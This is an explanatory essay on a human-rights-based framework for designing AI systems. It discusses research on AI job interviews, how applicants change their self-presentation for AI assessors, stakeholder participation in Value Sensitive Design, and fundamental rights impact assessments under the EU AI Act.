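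So the claim that AI cannot hold a useful interview was based on older systems. The results are less reassuring about self-representation, which Jabarian and Henkel did not measure directly. Applicants found the AI interviews less natural, 5% ended theirs because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. Applicants also asked the AI fewer questions. Jabarian and Henkel count this as an improvement because such questions are associated with fewer offers in human interviews, but van der Ploeg's participants had wanted to ask questions to find out what the employer was looking for. Although recruiters scored AI-led interviews higher, they relied less on those scores and more on a language test when deciding whom to hire, so the part of the process where applicants spoke for themselves counted for less.

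Humans did the evaluating in that experiment, so it cannot settle whether software should score people. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of interview that the Delft researchers had criticised. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and had both recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool score 1,019 recorded interviews. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' success a year later, measured by whether they had found a job, their employment status and their seniority. Shortlists based on the AI scores also included more women and more people from underrepresented racial minorities. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their impression of the first answer affected how they scored the rest.

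This is strong evidence that such scores aren't worthless. It doesn't show that the tool measures teamwork, though, and career success partly reflects the decisions of other employers, some of whom may use similar software. It also doesn't affect the moral half of the 2023 argument. If the tool gives Paul a low score, the fact that it is right about most people doesn't give him any more say in the matter, and judging him by that score could still be data determinism. The moral argument would be stronger if it didn't depend on doubts about accuracy.

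The interview format itself led some applicants to drop out, losing any chance to represent themselves. Avery and colleagues found that requiring a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. The most qualified were among those who left, and women were less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. In a separate experiment, people interested in the jobs said recorded interviews seemed less fair and more competitive. Adaptive questions do not necessarily keep applicants from dropping out. *Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments with AI interviews that include follow-up questions, in which only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed the required 30 to 40 minutes.

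### What applicants think the AI wants

The Delft researchers were mainly concerned with what software does to an applicant's answers, but people also change their answers when they expect software to judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive because they believed that AI values analytical traits.

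In one of the studies, people who described themselves without any assessment averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale of how analytically they approach tasks. Those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. Both groups that expected assessment adjusted their answers a little, which is part of representing yourself. The larger shift under AI assessment is a problem because applicants base it on a guess about the system. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would pass under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

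Most of this evidence comes from online panels, where participants rated or ranked their own traits but were not interviewed. The effects in the ranking tasks were small. Goergen and colleagues also ran a real advertisement on the freelancing site Upwork, where 278 applicants showed the same pattern, but they could not guarantee random assignment.

These results most strongly support Van der Ploeg's second requirement, managing expectations. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to consider why their beliefs about the algorithm might be wrong, the effect disappeared. In another study, they told participants that it was a mistake to think algorithms ignore emotion and intuition, and the participants then presented themselves as even less analytical than they did for a human. An employer would therefore have to describe what its own system rewards, since a vague reassurance could push applicants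 too far the other way. Van der Ploeg also noted that the more applicants know about a system, the more easily they can game it.

For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and interviewed 17 people about recorded AI interviews, then tested changes to feedback and user control with 180 participants in six groups. Letting participants edit their answers improved their sense of autonomy and competence. They found recording again useful but sometimes frustrating, and having both options made it harder to decide what to do. They found encouraging feedback supportive, and evaluative feedback helpful but distant. These results support the direction of van der Ploeg's design with a larger sample, although Sakib and colleagues measured how participants felt, not whether an employer understood them better.

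The case for escalation is more mixed. A review of AI recruitment, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which a human manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. Such reactions matter to employers. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment with 1,919 people, found that those who thought an employer had the right to decide in a given way were less inclined to withdraw. But a human at the end of the process does not undo what happens earlier. In a study by Goergen and colleagues, people who were told that AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision still presented themselves as more analytical than they did for a human alone. Applicants' reactions are also a poor measure of whether a review corrects mistakes,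 since people could feel better treated even if the review never changes a decision.

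## What are the main objections, and how has the framework been received?

Paperguide, a search site for research papers, listed 143 citations for Aizenberg and van den Hoven's 2020 paper in July 2026. Counts differ between databases, and a citation is weak evidence that anyone used the method. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022), for example, lists the paper among its references. It also warns that human review of an algorithm's decisions respects everyone affected only if the reviewer has the time and care to consider what the model leaves out. That much attention usually cancels the cost savings that motivated automation. The 2020 framework faces the same problem because it relies on human discretion in individual cases.

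The designer Jana Thompson summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in the month it came out. In *Research summary*, Thompson (2020) welcomed the attention to design as well as algorithms and repeated the questions that Aizenberg and van den Hoven had left open, but added no criticism of her own. Van der Ploeg's thesis on hiring applied one of the paper's ideas, but it also came from Delft, so the idea was not taken up independently.

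Objections to Value Sensitive Design, participatory projects and human rights also apply to the framework, though some apply better than others.

### Who decides?

Aizenberg and van den Hoven end with several questions about procedure. Who chooses the stakeholders, and how? How can a team tell whether they have reached consensus? Who decides when there have been enough rounds of investigation? Should an outside body certify the process?

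Whoever chooses which stakeholders to invite can steer the result. Suppose a city wants software that selects benefit claimants for fraud checks. If it invites caseworkers, a taxpayers' group and one claimants' organisation, most participants may accept a search of claimants' bank records, but a dozen people whom the city once wrongly accused of fraud probably wouldn't.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven answer partly that experience will help, as they expect case studies to lead to protocols and certification procedures for particular sectors. For the rest, they turn to the 2011 United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, companies have a responsibility to avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms and to address the harms that occur, while states have a duty to protect people. Applied to AI, this makes the organisation that introduces a system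 responsible for designing it well. The state and democratic institutions oversee the process, settle disputes that stakeholders cannot resolve, and make sure the public can scrutinise what happened.

This helps with consensus, since a team doesn't need unanimity if someone else can rule on what remains in dispute. It leaves open whom the team should invite and when it should stop. It is also less convincing when the state introduces the system, as in the city's case. The overseer would then have to be a court or an authority independent of the city.

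Other projects have the same gap. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied Value Sensitive Design to AI and found that researchers rarely explain how they identified their stakeholders. One suggestion in that literature is to search public debates and online forums for people the team has overlooked, and to repeat the search as circumstances change.

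### Participation without power

A well-chosen group of participants may still have no influence. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, summarise research on "participation washing", in which an organisation engages people only superficially. Delgado and colleagues described a spectrum from consulting participants to giving them ownership. Corbett and colleagues found many projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

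Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs. People must understand enough to decide whether to take part, they must be free to refuse, and they must be able to shape the outcome. The 2020 framework does well on the lowest rung, because a written hierarchy lets participants see the reasons for each requirement. It is weaker on the top rung, because its rule for rejecting AI gives participants no veto if the client wants to go ahead. Aizenberg and van den Hoven also hope that products designed in this way will gain more acceptance and trust, but a company could try to win that trust with less effort by holding a workshop and ignoring the results.

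State oversight would help if the overseer could compare what participants asked for with what the company built. It would also help if the client agreed before the first meeting on which norms it cannot overrule. Neither is part of the current method.

Some people are also hard to include at all. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, all of whom influence AI without a direct relationship with a particular system. They also mention the Reddit moderators who made some 8,000 forums private in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. The 2020 paper's idea of a stakeholder is broad enough to include such people, but its process suits a system with a definite setting, such as one city's fraud checks. There is no obvious group to invite for a language model trained on millions of people's writing, which other companies then put to thousands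 of uses. Only one of Cociancig and Heuer's 37 studies mentions generative AI.

In a position paper, *Who Is in the Room?*, De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that record the resuscitation of children in hospital. The opt-in from the 2020 paper's privacy example would fail in such an emergency, because nobody can ask distressed parents for meaningful consent while doctors are trying to save their child. De Masi and colleagues propose that the hospital record under its own authority and contact the family within 48 hours. The family could then allow or refuse each use of the footage, such as staff training or algorithm development, and the most restrictive setting would apply until they chose. Nobody has tested this proposal, and it still gives the child no say, but it shows how a team could keep the norm of informed consent while changing the design requirement beneath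 it.

### Do rights lose their force?

Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat rights as moral values, and a lawyer might worry that this weakens them. A woman whose employer discriminates against her can go to court, where the employer cannot defend itself by showing that workshop participants approved of its software. But when a right is treated as a value in a hierarchy, participants interpret it, weigh it against other values, and may settle for a weak version because money is short. The design could then require less than the law does, although Aizenberg and van den Hoven correctly point out that it can also require more.

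The law also allows trade-offs, but under stricter conditions. Article 52 of the Charter permits limits on rights only if a law provides for them, they are necessary and proportionate, and they leave the essence of the right intact. A design team could borrow this test, which would require the city to show that it could not check for fraud adequately without bank records before asking claimants to give up that much privacy. Aizenberg and van den Hoven come close to this when they ask which data a task needs, but they set no general test for trading one value against another. The simplest safeguard is to treat the law as a minimum that stakeholders cannot agree to lower.

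Treating rights as values also has an advantage, which is that a design team can hold a company to the Charter's values whether or not a court would enforce them. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so people often cannot rely on it directly against a private company. Discrimination and data protection laws do bind companies, but they don't cover everything in the Charter.

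Aizenberg and van den Hoven acknowledge that human rights are "not unproblematic or uncontroversial" and cite Stephen Hopgood's book *The Endtimes of Human Rights*, but they do not discuss the dispute. Rights language may also miss some harms, probably including those spread thinly over many people. For example, the electricity used to train a large model affects the climate without violating the dignity of anyone in particular. Friedman and her colleagues include environmental sustainability in their list of 13 values for Value Sensitive Design. It does not appear in any of the 2020 paper's three tiers, even though Article 37 of the Charter concerns environmental protection. A team could add it, since the paper's list is open, but somebody would have to think of it, and participants are more likely to raise harms to themselves.

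The framework also risks false consensus. Almost everyone supports dignity, so a bank and the people it refuses to lend to can agree on it while disagreeing about every loan. The lower levels of the hierarchy answer this objection well because they require participants to state what dignity requires of this bank, but the answer fails if the bank publishes only the top of the hierarchy.

### Why the EU Charter?

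The four values come from a document that binds 27 countries, but companies sell AI systems around the world. In *A Human Rights Approach to Responsible AI*, Gabriel, Mitchell and Gebru (2022) start instead from universal human rights, which they treat as values that people recognise across cultures. A writer in UX Magazine based a method called Human Rights Centered Design on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948). The writer asked designers to consider the digital rights of people beyond their own countries.

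Aizenberg and van den Hoven considered basing their analysis on the Universal Declaration but decided against it. Societies interpret international human rights differently, so they thought such an analysis would have to be even more abstract to avoid imposing one region's perspective. Other researchers would then have to repeat the work for each region. The EU is also culturally diverse, but its shared institutions and law allowed a more concrete analysis. They say they do not want to impose the EU's view elsewhere and expect other societies to make different choices, though they think many of their conclusions would carry over.

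The choice between the Charter and the Declaration matters less at the top of the hierarchy than lower down. The Declaration's first article already contains all four values, if its "spirit of brotherhood" counts as solidarity. Lower down, the Charter has a separate right to the protection of personal data, which is useful for AI. The Declaration was written before databases and has no such right, but its Article 23 includes a right to "protection against unemployment", which would have given the framework a firmer basis for its concern about drivers who lose their jobs to self-driving buses.

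A regional starting point is reasonable for a city's fraud checks, where the city and the claimants are subject to the same law. It is harder to apply to a hiring tool that a company builds in one region and sells in several. The company could run a separate process in each region, which would be expensive, or apply one region's norms to everyone.

### Does the framework supply an ethical standard?

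Friedman and her colleagues deliberately avoided tying Value Sensitive Design to one ethical theory, and offered their list of values as a starting point. Critics think this leaves designers without a way to tell good values from bad ones. According to Cociancig and Heuer, Manders-Huits warned that a team which draws moral conclusions from interviews risks the naturalistic fallacy, here inferring what ought to be done from what people want. Ransan-Cooper and colleagues complained of a missing "ethical yardstick" for deciding which values should take priority. Only two of the 37 studies took their values from an explicit ethical theory, one of them using Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control.

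Fixing the top values answers part of this criticism. If most residents of the city dislike benefit claimants, their dislike does not become a value, and anyone who proposes a harsher system has to explain how it serves dignity or equality. But the same problem arises when residents interpret those values. They could accept that privacy matters and still decide that monthly searches of claimants' bank accounts are compatible with it. The framework requires them to give a reason but provides no standard for judging whether the reason is good enough. For that, it still needs the philosophical accounts of privacy and fairness that other Delft authors consider essential.

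Other critics object that designers too often impose values from existing lists instead of learning them from stakeholders, which makes the process less inclusive. This objection applies to Aizenberg and van den Hoven's solution, since it imposes four values. These are so general that participants keep most of their freedom to interpret them. But being so general, they also rule out less than a stricter ethical theory would.

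### Impact assessments and the AI Act

Organisations can already use a human rights impact assessment to examine how a system would affect people's rights. Aizenberg and van den Hoven consider this close to their own method, particularly the version Alessandro Mantelero proposed in 2018, which also goes beyond legal compliance and involves consulting the people affected. They say an assessment identifies harms to avoid ("what not"), while a design process also identifies needs to support ("what yes").

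An assessor examining the city's fraud software might conclude that false accusations could leave families without income, and recommend a complaints desk. In a design process, claimants might explain that most of their errors come from a confusing form and that they would like a phone call before a mistake becomes a debt. The city could then build software that finds likely mistakes and prompts a caseworker to call. The two methods complement each other because the design team can turn concerns from the assessment into requirements.

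Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. They must describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific risks those groups face, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

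| | Article 27 | The 2020 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Any organisation that chooses to |
| When | Before first use, with updates when the details change | From before a design exists, in repeated rounds |
| Role of affected people | The organisation must identify them | They help to write the norms and requirements |
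| Result | A record of risks and safeguards | A design with reasons for each feature, or a decision not to use AI |
| Outside check | The organisation notifies a market surveillance authority | The authors propose state oversight |

The Act is stronger on obligation and on what happens after something goes wrong, but weaker on participation. A recital encourages organisations to involve affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require it. Organisations also usually assess a product that someone else has already built, when they can change their own procedures more easily than the software. The city would probably have to assess its fraud software, but a private company that ranks job applicants generally would not, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk. Article 27 therefore mostly does not cover hiring, the Delft researchers' main practical case.

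The duty does not apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the duties in the chapter containing Article 27 will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

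Preparations for fundamental rights impact assessments have continued. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire that organisations would fill in. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released a free desktop program for these assessments. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the program rates four risk indicators for each right affected. Such ratings may help an organisation decide which risks to deal with first, but they should not be treated as measurements, given Kroes and Van de Poel's doubts about measuring values.

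Article 27 and the 2020 paper both draw on the Charter, and impact assessments are older than either, so the similarities between the two texts are not evidence that one influenced the other.

### How often do people use such methods?

De Masi and colleagues write that a review of 819 health care articles found only nine with "meaningful engagement" with Value Sensitive Design. Long, Novak and Walsh, who published the review as *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (2025), do not describe their criteria that way. They searched the medical database PubMed for work from 2022 to January 2024 on AI, design and values, then looked for studies of specific AI applications that contained elements of Value Sensitive Design, whether or not the researchers had named it.

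Nine out of 819 is therefore not a rate of use, because many of the other articles may have dealt with something else. Of the nine, six identified values, but only two examined the context of use, and only those two addressed prototyping. Most concentrated on values that matter to individuals and professionals, especially trust, and paid little attention to equity or justice. A team that started from equality and solidarity would at least have to discuss equity and justice.

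Two of the nine show what such work can achieve. In Denmark, Cenci and colleagues held workshops to design an app that tracks the location of people with dementia. The 41 participants, who included people with dementia, their relatives and data scientists, worked through conflicts between their needs and helped choose the values behind the design. Cagliero and colleagues interviewed 17 patients, clinicians and designers about software that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that doctors can discuss those patients' wishes with them in time. The conflicts they found led the design team to make clear that the prediction was meant only to prompt these discussions.

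Cociancig and Heuer report more favourable results for researchers who name the method. They found 474 studies with "value sensitive design" in the abstract and kept the 37 that applied it to AI without altering its principles. Of these, 21 included all three types of investigation, but only one reported repeating any phase. In an earlier review of 17 projects outside AI, Winkler and Spiekermann found four that reported doing so. Some teams may have repeated a phase without saying so, and others planned to redesign their systems after publication.

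Both reviews cover published research, so they reveal little about what companies do. Long and colleagues concluded that they could not yet recommend broad use of Value Sensitive Design in studies of health care AI, and called for more comprehensive research on it.
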